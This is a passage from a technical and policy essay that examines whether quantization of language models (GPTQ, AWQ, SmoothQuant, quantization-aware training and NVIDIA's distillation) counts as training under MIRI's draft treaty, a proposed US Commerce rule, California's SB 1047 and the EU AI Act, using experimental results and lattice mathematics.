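Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and rounding shifts these to 70% and 30%, a divergence of about 0.023. Distillation pushes the student back towards 60% and 40%. If the text continues with the first token, next-token training pushes the student's probability for that token towards 100%, further from the original. Over a large body of text, next-token training moves the student towards the patterns of that text, whether or not the original model shared them.

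Xin and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the two methods on Llama Nemotron Super V1, a model with 49 billion weights. They quantized it to 4 bits and trained it on about 0.3 billion tokens, once with the next-token loss and once with the distillation loss. On held-out text, next-token training gave a cross-entropy of 0.408, the same as the original model. But its KL divergence from the original was 0.311, against 0.004 after distillation. A divergence of 0.311 means that the original gives the tokens it would itself choose about 36% more probability, on a geometric average, than the copy does. Distillation's low figure is expected, because it trains the model to reduce KL divergence. The next-token result is more informative, because it shows that a model can match the original's loss while its outputs have changed considerably. Xin and colleagues write that next-token training was "effectively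 acting as an additional post-training stage". They weren't writing about treaties, but MIRI's draft has a stricter limit for post-training, and on this description the procedure would fall under it.

Small models in the ParetoQ experiments show a similar change. After 4-bit training, MobileLLM-1.5B, a model for phones, averaged 63.6% on eight reasoning tests, slightly above the original's 62.7%, but its perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 7.8 to 11.0. Quantizing the original with GPTQ instead made it slightly worse on both measures, with an average of 61.8% and a perplexity of 8.2.

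Distillation takes all its training targets from the original model. GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant also use no outside targets, but unlike them, distillation runs a backward pass through the whole model, often over billions of tokens. An agreement therefore couldn't separate calibration from training just by asking whether a procedure uses outside targets.

### How much data the methods use

*LLM-QAT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023) reported the first use of quantization-aware training on large language models. The original training data was unavailable, so the model generated its own. It started from a random token, chose the most likely continuation for the first three to five tokens, and then sampled from its own probabilities. About 100,000 passages, each up to 1,024 tokens long, were enough for distillation on a single machine with eight chips.

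The choice of training text affected the results. On LLaMA-7B with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, training on text the model had generated gave an average accuracy of 63.1% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 61.5% for web pages from C4 and 58.1% for WikiText-2. The original model scored 66.2%. Training on WikiText-2 lowered the quantized model's perplexity on that collection to 5.5, about half of the original's 10.7. The LLM-QAT paper reports using distillation throughout, but distillation alone does not easily explain this drop, since a faithful copy would have stayed near 10.7. The quantized model seems to have learned some patterns from WikiText-2 itself.

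*EfficientQAT* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computing resources needed by splitting the training into two stages. The first stage trains one block of layers at a time to reproduce the original block's output, using 4,096 passages of 2,048 tokens. This objective closely resembles GPTQ's, but a backward pass within the block adjusts every weight and step size. The second stage freezes the stored integers and trains only the step sizes, across the whole model, on 4,096 longer passages. Together, the two stages use about 25 million tokens, roughly 100 times as many as GPTQ.

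At 2 bits, Llama-2-7B reached an accuracy of 60.1% with both stages, 59.0% with the block stage alone and 40.7% with neither. Most of the gain came from the block stage, which only copies the original model. Running both stages on Llama-2-70B took 41 hours on one A100 chip.

The same method can teach a model new skills if the training data include examples of them. Chen and colleagues also trained the first-generation LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. The resulting 4-bit model scored 41.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the 16-bit model they started from scored 34.6%. The same procedure did both the quantization and the instruction training, so someone who knew only that a developer had run EfficientQAT could not tell whether the developer wanted a smaller copy or a better model.

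ParetoQ uses far more data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about 10 billion tokens at 3 and 4 bits, and after about 30 billion at 2 bits and below. They trained with AdamW, making 40,000 updates at 3 and 4 bits and 120,000 at the lower bit widths. The weights also changed more at 2 bits and below, by around 40% of their original total size, compared with 10–20% at 3 and 4 bits. Liu and colleagues suggest that training at 3 or 4 bits compensates for rounding errors by moving weights among nearby grid values, while at 2 bits or fewer the model has to form new internal representations. If they are right, "quantization-aware training" can mean either repairing the original model or partly rebuilding it.

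### Quantization inside the main training run

A developer who plans to release a quantized model can include quantization in the original training run. Dremov and colleagues, working at Apple, write that developers of models for personal devices usually plan the quantized phase in advance. The developer must then decide how to divide a fixed amount of training between the full-precision phase and the quantized one. The model can't adapt to the grid if the quantized phase is too short, and it trains on approximate gradients for too much of the run if the phase is too long.

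The ParetoQ experiments put the best share for the quantized phase at about 10%, based on a model with 125 million weights and a total of 100 billion tokens. Dremov and colleagues ran 757 quantization-aware training experiments and found that the best share grows with the length of training. Their estimate is

f = exp(−6.73 / ln S)

where f is the share of tokens for the quantized phase and S is the total number of training tokens divided by the size of the quantized weights in bytes. A 4-bit model with 1 billion weights takes up 0.5 billion bytes. If its developer trains it on 10 billion tokens, S is 20 and the best share is about 11%. With 500 billion tokens, S is 1,000 and the share rises to about 38%. For the model in the ParetoQ test the formula gives about 40% at 4 bits, so the two findings conflict. The groups used different training recipes, and the exact share probably depends on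 the recipe.

Choosing the wrong share of training tokens for the quantized phase matters most at very low bit widths. For 1-bit models, Dremov and colleagues estimate that the best share could reach the same loss as a fixed 10% with about half the tokens. They also saved tokens at 4 bits by starting the quantized phase before the final reduction of the learning rate, instead of finishing full-precision training first. The saving was about 13% for a model with 816 million weights.

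The quantized phase makes up 38% of the training run, and during it the model learns language while adapting to the quantization grid. Quantization is therefore part of training here, rather than a separate step afterward. An agreement that exempted "quantization" without specifying which kind could exempt all the tokens in that phase from its limit.

### NVIDIA's distilled models

NVIDIA has released several models that it quantized by distillation, including Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and the 30-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Nano. They use NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, in which each block of 16 values shares a scale. Only part of each model is 4-bit. In Nemotron 3 Nano, for instance, the attention layers and the layers just before them stay at 16 bits.

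Xin and colleagues chose distillation because repeating a modern model's training with rounded weights would be complicated. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Some also merge several versions of the model. Training with rounded weights on example answers alone is simpler, but it can undo the gains from reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

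| Model | Original, 16 bits | 4 bits, no training | 4 bits, next-token training | 4 bits, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49B) | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7B) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

AceReason gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning, and next-token training made it far worse than the quantized model with no further training. Distillation recovered most of the loss. The test has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or less mean little, but the fall to 46.1 is much too large to dismiss.

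Distillation worked even with unsuitable data. AceReason scored 62.0 after training on programming text alone, the same as with programming and mathematics together. With random tokens it scored 60.0, slightly above the untrained version, though on two other tests it fell slightly below. On the 2024 AIME, the model did better when the training data included the original's wrong solutions (71.9) than when it included only correct ones (70.5). These results fit a procedure that restores the original's behavior and doesn't depend on the text for new knowledge. Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored lower with a larger teacher from the same family, which had 12 billion weights (69.8), than with its own original as the teacher (71.5).

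Outside answers did influence one step, the choice of which weights to keep. Of the many versions of the model saved during each run, Xin and colleagues took the ten with the lowest validation loss and kept the one with the best average score on the evaluation tests. The correct answers to those tests never entered the loss, but choosing the weights this way probably makes the scores look a little better than they would on new tests.

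### Comparison with calibration

The table leaves out SmoothQuant, which is mainly an 8-bit method. Unless marked otherwise, the last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaMA-3 8B lost in the ParetoQ comparison. In that comparison, the original model averaged 70.2% on eight tests, and each row of weights shared one step size.

| Method | Data | What the quantized model has to match | Outside targets | Updates by gradient | Optimizer state | Accuracy lost at 4 / 3 / 2 bits |
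|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 262,000 tokens | Output of each original layer | No | None; one pass with a formula | None | 2.6 / 14.5 / 32.0 |
| AWQ | A small sample of text | Output of each original layer | No | None; tries 20 exponents per layer | None | 2.0 / 6.8 / 32.6 |
| LLM-QAT | Up to about 100 million tokens | Original model's probabilities | No | About 12,500 for one pass over the data | Two averages per weight | 1.9 / 8.6 / 18.5 |
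| EfficientQAT | 25 million tokens | Output of each original block, then the training text | In the second stage | 4,096 per block, then 128 for the step sizes | Only for the part in training | – / 1.2 / 9.2* |
| ParetoQ | 10 billion tokens; 30 billion at 2 bits | Next token in the text | Yes | 40,000; 120,000 at 2 bits | Two averages per weight | 1.2 / 1.8 / 3.2 |
| NVIDIA's distillation | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens | Original model's probabilities | Only in choosing the final version | Many; the number depends on the batch size | For the whole model | At most 1.5 at 4 bits** |

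\* This figure covers five tests, with a step size for every 128 weights. On the same tests at 3 bits, GPTQ lost 8.0 points and AWQ lost 3.8.
\*\* This figure is from the 2025 AIME, a harder test, so it is not comparable with the others.

The data column has no obvious place to draw a line. EfficientQAT uses about 100 times as much text as GPTQ, and ParetoQ uses at least 400 times as much as EfficientQAT. The number of gradient updates divides the table cleanly, with zero for GPTQ and AWQ and thousands for the other methods with reported counts.

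### Where the extra training pays

Quantization-aware training has little benefit at 8 bits. With weights, activations and stored context all at 8 bits, LLaMA-30B scored 71.1% after SmoothQuant and 70.8% after LLM-QAT, against 71.4% for the original. With 4-bit weights and nothing else quantized, training also adds little to larger models. Liu and colleagues found GPTQ slightly ahead of LLM-QAT on LLaMA-13B, at 67.1% against 66.7%, and on LLaMA-30B, at 70.3% against 70.1%. LLM-QAT beat GPTQ by 3.5 points on the 7-billion-weight model, but round-to-nearest also beat GPTQ on that model. Xin and colleagues report that very large models also do well in NVFP4 without training.

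Training helps much more when a developer quantizes several parts of the model at once. In one LLM-QAT test, LLaMA-30B had 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit cache, which stores activations from earlier tokens for reuse as the model generates text. It scored 69.9% after training, compared with 42.5% using round-to-nearest and 40.7% using SmoothQuant.

Quantization-aware training helps most at 2 bits. Random guessing would score about 35% on the eight ParetoQ tests, and GPTQ and AWQ left LLaMA-3 8B only 2 to 3 points above that, while ParetoQ's 2-bit version scored 67.0%. Small models gain more than large ones. Models trained on more text also gain more, because longer training makes the weights harder to round. Chen and colleagues found that at 3 bits EfficientQAT beat GPTQ by 6.8 points on Llama-3-8B but by only 0.3 on the older and larger Llama-2-70B.

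An agreement that permitted calibration but prohibited quantization-aware training would therefore hinder developers of large 4-bit models very little. It would hinder developers of 2-bit models for phones much more, though they would have alternatives. QuIP#, a method that stores groups of weights as entries in a shared codebook, scored 70.9% on Llama-2-70B at 2 bits, compared with 69.5% for EfficientQAT and 72.4% for the original model. Chen and colleagues class QuIP# as post-training quantization, not as training. By their count, it took 300 GPU-hours, about seven times as many as EfficientQAT.

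## The case that calibration is compression

Suppose the grid had so many values that every original weight lay exactly on it. GPTQ would then round each weight to itself, so the rounding error and the compensation calculated from it would both be zero. The file would be unchanged, whatever text the developer used for calibration. Next-token training would still change the weights, because a finished model is rarely at an exact minimum of the loss on a new text, so the gradient would not be zero.

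This contrast is the core of the view that calibration is compression. The supporting research is about engineering and mathematics, not treaties, so applying it to one is an inference.

### The original model as the target

The earlier pair of weights, both 0.6, shows that the data have less influence as the grid gets finer. On a grid of whole numbers, GPTQ gives (1, 0) if the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and (1, 1) if it is −0.9. With a step of 0.25, the results are closer, at (0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5). With a step of 0.1, 0.6 is on the grid, so GPTQ returns (0.6, 0.6) for any correlation. The data matter only because the grid has too few values. On a very fine grid, the rescaling in AWQ and SmoothQuant would also leave the model's output unchanged.

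Birnick (2025), in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*, points out that a later layer can be quantized to match its output in the original model, even though its inputs now come from quantized layers. The best weights are then not the original ones, because they must also correct errors from earlier layers. A fine grid for this layer alone would therefore not recover its original weights, though a fine grid for every layer would, and in both cases the target is still the original model's output.

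Distilling a model into a quantized copy of itself passes the same test, because the divergence between the model and its copy is also zero on a fine enough grid. Anyone who exempts GPTQ on this ground must also exempt that kind of distillation, or give another reason to treat GPTQ differently.

### What GPTQ keeps from the text

Another reason to classify calibration as compression is that GPTQ uses little of the text, and its calculation contains no record of which token came next. Fitting a layer to a set of correct answers Y by least squares requires two tables: XXᵀ, which records how the layer's inputs X vary together, and YXᵀ, which links the inputs to the answers. GPTQ uses the layer's own outputs, WX, as the answers, so the second table is WXXᵀ, which can be computed from the weights W and the first table.

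XXᵀ is a sum over tokens, so it doesn't record their order either, and shuffling the columns of X would leave GPTQ's result the same. Shuffling the words before the forward pass would still change X, because a token's activations depend on the words before it.

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, that any two sets of inputs with the same XXᵀ pose the same rounding problem, apart from a rotation or reflection. An engineer could replace every column of X with a suitable mixture of all the columns, so that no column corresponded to a real token, and GPTQ would still produce the same weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and GPTQ's usual sample of about 262,000 tokens, X contains about 1.07 billion numbers and XXᵀ only 8.4 million distinct ones. The software can add each batch's contribution to a running total of XXᵀ and then delete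 the activations.

Correlations are still information about the text, however, and GPTQ computes them for the inputs of every layer. The small size of XXᵀ limits how much information from the calibration text could enter the model, but doesn't prove that none does.

### Rounding as a search for a nearby lattice point

Chen and Birnick, working independently, also proved that GPTQ is the same procedure as an algorithm László Babai published in 1986. Babai's algorithm looks for a lattice point close to a given target and has nothing to do with learning.

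A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors, called a basis. For example, the points in the plane with whole-number coordinates form a lattice. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are one basis for it, and (3, 1) and (5, 2) are another. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target, which is usually not in the lattice. This problem is NP-hard, like the rounding problem that GPTQ addresses.

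Over the calibration sample, each input to a layer takes one value per token, and these values form a vector. The output of one row of the layer's weights is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights must be whole-number multiples of the grid's step, the possible outputs form a lattice. The layer error is the squared distance from the original row's output to the lattice point that the quantizer chooses.

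Babai's algorithm divides the lattice into parallel planes, one for each whole-number value of a single coefficient. It picks the plane nearest the target, which fixes that coefficient, then projects the target onto that plane and repeats within it, in one fewer dimension.

With two weights, the planes are lines. Two inputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 correspond to vectors of length 1, about 26 degrees apart. The target is 0.6 times the first vector plus 0.6 times the second. On the nearest line, the first coefficient is 1. Projecting the target onto this line changes the second coefficient from 0.6 to 0.24, which rounds to 0. GPTQ's compensation formula gave the same 0.24 because its adjustment of the remaining weights is a projection onto the nearest plane.

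Babai's algorithm conventionally starts with the last basis vector and GPTQ starts with the first column, so they agree if one of them runs in reverse. Chen and colleagues reverse GPTQ, while Birnick reverses the basis. The equivalence also leaves out basis reduction, a step that usually comes before Babai's algorithm and replaces the basis with shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors that generate the same lattice.

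Babai's guarantee on the error carries over to GPTQ. For each row of weights,

layer error ≤ ¼ Σ s_j² d_j

where s_j is the grid's step for weight j. The number d_j is the squared length of the part of input j's vector that is perpendicular to the vectors of all the inputs whose weights GPTQ has yet to round. In the example the step is 1 and the two values of d are 0.19 and 1, so the error can't exceed 0.2975. GPTQ's actual error was 0.088. Round-to-nearest had an error of 0.608, about twice GPTQ's worst case.

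The guarantee holds only if the step sizes are fixed in advance and no input is an exact combination of the others. GPTQ ensures the second condition by adding a small constant to the diagonal. The guarantee also requires, most importantly, that no weight fall outside the grid. The original GPTQ clips such weights, and Chen and colleagues note that the resulting errors can break the bound, though clipping does not affect the equivalence. They expect an analysis without clipping to suit the newest 4-bit floating-point formats, which set the scale of each small group by its largest weight. Even where the bound holds, it covers only one layer at a time on the calibration inputs, so it does not guarantee how the whole model behaves on other text.

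One method that Chen and colleagues built to avoid clipping is literally compression. It runs GPTQ on an unlimited grid of whole numbers, then stores the results with Huffman coding, which engineers have used for decades to shrink ordinary files. Huffman coding assigns short codes to frequent values and long codes to rare ones. On Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, this method gave the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared.

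### A different measure of distance

The lattice also shows how close GPTQ is to round-to-nearest. If w is a row of original weights and q its quantized version, the layer error is

(q − w) XXᵀ (q − w)ᵀ

This is a squared distance between the old and new weights, in which XXᵀ determines how much each change counts. Round-to-nearest minimizes the ordinary squared distance, which has the identity matrix in place of XXᵀ. Both methods look for grid values near the original weights, but the calibration data change how distance is measured.

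Birnick shows that as the constant on the diagonal grows, the best solution becomes plain rounding, so a developer can even move gradually from GPTQ to round-to-nearest. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, GPTQ's answer changes from (1, 0) to the round-to-nearest answer (1, 1) once the constant exceeds 2.6 times the average diagonal entry. The constant is usually set to 0.01 times that average. If round-to-nearest is compression, it is hard to name a setting at which the procedure turns into learning.

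JPEG treats pictures similarly. It rounds fine detail more coarsely than broad areas of light and dark, because people notice errors in fine detail less. Engineers call this compression, although the rounding is based on evidence about what viewers notice. The comparison is imperfect, since JPEG encoders commonly use standard rounding tables, whereas a developer can choose different calibration text for every model.

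### What researchers mean by "post-training"

The field's vocabulary also supports the compression view. Frantar and colleagues divide quantization into methods that work during training and "post-training" methods, which compress a finished model "in one shot, without retraining". They contrast GPTQ with earlier "training-based" techniques. Because the calibration text was generic, they also describe GPTQ's test results as "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no examples from the tasks. In this usage, calibrating a model on web pages does not count as preparing it for a test.

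But the same researchers also classify AdaRound and AdaQuant as post-training methods. Both use gradient descent to adjust the rounding, and AdaQuant does so with the straight-through estimator that quantization-aware training uses. "Post-training" in this literature mainly means that the method starts from a finished model and needs little data and time, typically a few thousand samples and a few hours. The term is good evidence that engineers see calibration as a separate and less demanding stage, but it doesn't show that the stage involves no learning.

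The term "post-training" is also risky in a treaty, because language-model developers use it for instruction training and reinforcement learning too, which MIRI's draft agreement limits more strictly. A negotiator who relied on the quantization literature to exempt "post-training methods" could exempt much of what the draft is meant to restrict.

### The Commerce Department's definition

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report large AI training runs every quarter. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines training in terms of learning, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Under this definition, training includes, but is not limited to, techniques such as unsupervised learning in pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback in fine-tuning.

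Calibration is a process that uses computing power, and its result depends on data. Whether it is training therefore depends on whether the model "learns", a word the proposed regulation doesn't define. The proposal also doesn't mention quantization, so either answer is an interpretation, not the department's position.

On the compression reading, the model learns nothing because calibration only tries to preserve what the model already does. The two techniques named in the definition support this reading, since both normally give a model abilities or behavior it didn't have. But the words "any process" and "not limited to" support a broader reading, and the definition doesn't require a backward pass, correct answers or improvement over the earlier model. GPTQ qualifies if learning means only that data shape the weights. The compression reading is therefore reasonable, but the definition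 doesn't require it.

The answer would hardly have affected anyone's reporting duties. The proposed trigger was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. GPTQ's run on OPT-175B comes to at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming the A100's top 16-bit speed, which is about 20 million times below the trigger. A company already above the trigger might have had to discuss quantized copies anyway, because the bureau's follow-up questions would have covered "training, developing, or producing" powerful models and the possession of their weights.

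The proposal rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Institute for Law & AI predicted that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped the rule. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) reports that President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* dates to 20 January 2025. There appears to have been no final rule or formal notice of withdrawal since. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still referred to an "absence of federal AI regulations". The definition therefore binds nobody, but it is a useful model for drafters. A later administration could try again, because the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation left in place.

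### The data still decide which errors remain

The main objection to the compression view is that two developers can start from the same model and the same grid and end up with different models solely because they calibrated on different text. The effect can also be large on inputs that the calibration sample lacked. If the pair of weights that GPTQ rounded to (1, 0) is later applied to inputs with a correlation of −0.9, the error is 0.952, about 30 times the 0.032 that plain rounding would have given. On inputs like those in the sample, GPTQ's rounding was much more accurate than plain rounding.

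Defenders of the compression view can accept all of this. Rounding to a coarse grid causes some loss, and the calibration text determines where the loss falls. A copy calibrated on English may retain more of the original's ability in English than in French, but the original already had both abilities. Defenders would therefore say that calibration selects which errors to accept and doesn't add an ability.

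Some of GPTQ's results fit this reply. Frantar and colleagues calibrated on web pages from C4, yet the perplexity of the 4-bit OPT-175B on C4 rose from 10.13 to 10.28, a larger rise than on WikiText-2. A model that had learned from those pages should have become better at predicting C4 text, which would have lowered its perplexity. By contrast, when researchers trained a quantized LLaMA-7B on WikiText-2, its perplexity on that dataset fell by about half.

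But the C4 result comes from generic text and is an average over many pages, so it can't rule out that calibrating on specially chosen text would give a model some specific behavior. The mathematics can't rule this out either, because the error bound doesn't limit the model's behavior on other inputs. The claim that calibration chooses among errors and doesn't add an ability is therefore empirical. A calibrated copy that could do something the original could not, and only after calibration on relevant text, would be strong evidence against it.

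## The case that calibration is learning

The case for calling calibration learning starts from how GPTQ chooses weights. It uses a version of linear regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. This argument applies whether or not the quantized copy gains an ability. Whether calibration legally counts as "training" depends on the wording of the legal text, and several drafters have chosen broad wording.

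### Calibration as regression

Linear regression predicts an answer by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. It uses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error over a set of examples. If the inputs form a matrix X and the correct answers a matrix Y, the error is ‖Y − WX‖². Provided no input is an exact combination of the others, the gradient is zero only at

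W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can calculate W directly from this formula, or it can start from arbitrary coefficients and adjust them in small steps along the gradient until it reaches the same values. Statisticians call both methods fitting, and you can't tell from the finished coefficients which one was used. GPTQ could therefore still be fitting the weights to data even though it has no backward pass.

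GPTQ solves a small regression each time it rounds a weight. In the earlier example, both weights are 0.6 and their inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Rounding the first weight to 1 adds 0.4 times the first input to the output. GPTQ then looks for the change e₂ in the second weight that best cancels this, so it minimizes

0.4² + e₂² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × e₂

The derivative is 2e₂ + 0.72, which is zero at e₂ = −0.36, the same compensation as before. A statistician would get this number by regressing the first input on the second and multiplying the slope, 0.9, by −0.4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the second weight from 0.6 to 0.528, then to 0.470, and reaches 0.244 after 20 steps, compared with 0.24 from the formula. From the second step on, the weight rounds to 0, so both methods store the same pair.

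Specialists describe the procedure in these terms. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) describes GPTQ's update as the best compensation "in a least-squares sense". *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) analyzes how a quantized linear regression model learns, and calls that analysis "closely related" to quantizing a language model one layer at a time. In a simplified model of GPTQ, *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) splits the layer error into the part that remains after the best possible compensation and the part that comes from rounding the compensated weights. In the example, the first part, which the regression could not explain, is 0.030 and the second is 0.058, which add up to GPTQ's error of 0.088.

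Like many procedures that fit data, GPTQ can also overfit, matching its calibration sample too closely and doing worse on other inputs. Round-to-nearest doesn't have this problem because it uses no sample.

The regression argument has a limit. An engineer can use least squares to fit a short polynomial to the sine function for use in a calculator. Few people would say that the calculator had learned trigonometry, because the engineer already knew the right answers and only wanted a faster way to compute them. GPTQ also starts from a known function, the original layer. Defenders of the learning view can reply that distillation copies a known function too and is commonly called training. But distillation usually trains a student that can't yet do what the teacher does, whereas GPTQ starts with the teacher's own weights. The mathematics is stronger evidence that GPTQ fits weights to data than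 that the model learns, so it matters whether a legal text refers to fitting or learning.

### Mitchell's definition of learning

The best-known definition of machine learning comes from *Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997). He describes learning as improvement at a task through experience, as judged by a performance measure. One of his examples is a program that learns to play checkers. The task is playing the game, the performance measure could be the share of games it wins, and the experience is practice. Under the formal version, which Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* gives in full, a program learns only in relation to a particular task, performance measure and type of experience.

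For GPTQ, the experience is the calibration sample. If the task is to reproduce a layer's output with 4-bit weights and the performance measure is the layer error, GPTQ learns. In the example, using this sample reduced the error from 0.608 to 0.088. Calibration also helps with text outside the sample. After calibration on web pages, the 4-bit OPT-175B predicted WikiText-2 much better than the round-to-nearest version did.

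GPTQ fails the test if the task is to predict text with no limit on how many bits the weights take. The program before the experience is then the 16-bit original, and the calibrated copy of OPT-175B predicted text slightly worse than that original overall, despite a small gain on LAMBADA.

Mitchell's definition allows either the quantizer or the language model to be the program that learns. The two tasks give different answers because they compare the calibrated model with different starting points. In the first, the quantizer learns if it makes better 4-bit copies with data than without. In the second, the language model learns if it predicts text better than it did before.

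The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Machine learning* has a slightly different version, in which performance must improve as experience increases. GPTQ should pass this test on the first task, up to a point. If the sample contained a single token, the two inputs in the example would look perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively, and GPTQ could easily choose the wrong rounding. More tokens bring the measured correlation closer to the true one. Once there are enough to put it on the correct side of 0.25, where the best rounding changes, more text doesn't improve the result.

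Ordinary compression software can also pass Mitchell's test. A Huffman coder that bases its codes on a sample of English will compress other English files more than it could without the sample. The task is to compress English, the performance measure is file size, and the experience is the sample. Learning and compression therefore overlap, and showing that GPTQ does one doesn't rule out the other. An agreement that regulated everything that learns in Mitchell's sense would cover some file compressors.

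### The MIRI draft's definition of a training run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", and training in which a model plays against itself or works through a planned sequence of material. A hyperparameter is a setting a developer chooses for a procedure, such as AWQ's exponent α. The draft doesn't mention quantization, so the verdicts in the table are interpretations of its wording.

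| Method | Does it change the parameters? | Does it optimize them? | Does it use search or learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Yes | Only in the sense that each weight moves as little as possible | No, unless the developer also searches for the best step size |
| SmoothQuant | Yes | Doubtful, because a fixed formula sets the scales | Only if the developer searches for α |
| AWQ | Yes | Yes, it keeps the exponent with the smallest layer error | Yes, it tries 20 exponents per layer |
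| GPTQ | Yes | Yes, it chooses grid values to reduce the layer error | Yes, if regression is learning or looking for a nearby lattice point is search |

All four are computational processes, and all four change weights, which the draft gives as an example of parameters. Plain round-to-nearest probably still falls outside the definition, because dividing by the step size and rounding is neither search nor learning. But a developer might try 50 step sizes and keep the one that gives the smallest rounding error in the weights. That is a search, and the definition doesn't require data, so this version could count as a training run even though it uses no calibration text.

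SmoothQuant is the hardest method to classify. Its scales come from a formula that isn't the solution to any stated optimization problem. A developer who uses the standard α of 0.5 does no search, but one who tries several values and keeps the best does a small search, and the result changes the weights. The same software with the same calibration text could therefore count as learning or not, depending on whether the developer tuned α.

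AWQ fits the definition's general wording best, because trying several exponents and keeping the best one is plainly a search. The list of examples makes this less certain, because the only hyperparameter searches it mentions are "large-scale" ones, and 20 candidates per layer is a small search.

GPTQ qualifies as training under this draft, whose definition covers "search" as well as "learning". GPTQ uses regression, which may count as learning. Even if it doesn't, GPTQ's equivalence with Babai's algorithm means that it searches for a nearby lattice point. Defenders of the compression view rely on that equivalence because it makes GPTQ look like geometry, but under this draft it supports classifying GPTQ as training.

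Defenders of the compression view have a better argument in the word "optimizes", which the draft doesn't define. The original weights already have a layer error of zero, and every quantized version has a higher error. Moving the weights away from their optimum while trying to limit the damage isn't obviously optimizing them. But engineers regularly speak of optimizing under a constraint, and GPTQ looks for the best weights the grid allows.

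The draft's definition of "post-training" covers only a "training run" that takes place after pre-training. GPTQ therefore has to meet the definition of a training run first, even though engineers call it "post-training quantization".

A separate definition covers "methods used to create frontier models", a broad category that includes model architectures, data curation and training algorithms. It expressly excludes only methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". All four quantization methods, including round-to-nearest, change the parameters, so the exclusion applies to none of them. They still aren't automatically covered, because a method must also be one that developers use to create AI models. Scher and colleagues based this exclusion on whether a method changes the parameters, but for a training run they also required that the process optimize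 them by search or learning. That difference supports leaving plain round-to-nearest outside the definition of a training run.

The wording is the same in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, which presents the text as a treaty.

### California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024), would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The bill defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* quotes a later version, which limits this definition to models covered by the bill and their derivatives.

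This definition covers calibration more easily than the MIRI draft's does, because it doesn't require optimization, search or learning. GPTQ and AWQ expose a trained model to text and adjust its weights as a result. So does SmoothQuant, because its scales depend on the activations that the text produces. Round-to-nearest uses no text, so the definition doesn't cover it. A developer who calibrated on text from the model's original training set could argue that the data were not "additional". If accepted, that argument would make the procedure's legal status depend on where the text came from.

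The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier version of the bill that defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights after initial training "by training the model with new data". Under that wording, calibration would be fine-tuning only if it were already training, so the definition would not settle whether calibration is training. The later version replaced "training" with "exposing", which describes what happens to the model without classifying it as training.

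GPTQ meets the bill's definition of fine-tuning on its face, but a defender of the compression view could point to another category in the bill. The law firm Pillsbury notes that "covered model derivatives" included copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", so the drafters evidently thought that some changes to a finished model were not fine-tuning. Quantization is a natural candidate, and round-to-nearest fits easily. The existence of the category doesn't put GPTQ in it, though. Which category GPTQ fell into would have made little practical difference, because both kinds of copy were derivatives. Fine-tuning could create a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about six million times as many as GPTQ needed for OPT-175B.

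The EU's AI Act defines training data but not training itself. Article 3(29), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Article 3(30) defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process".

The Act defines training data as data "used for training" a system "through fitting" its learnable parameters. A model's weights are learnable parameters, and GPTQ fits them to the calibration sample by least squares. If "through fitting" explains what training is, GPTQ's calibration text is training data. If fitting is only the method, and the data must also be "used for training" in some other sense, the definition assumes an answer to whether calibration is training. The first reading seems more natural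 because the Act gives no other account of what training involves.

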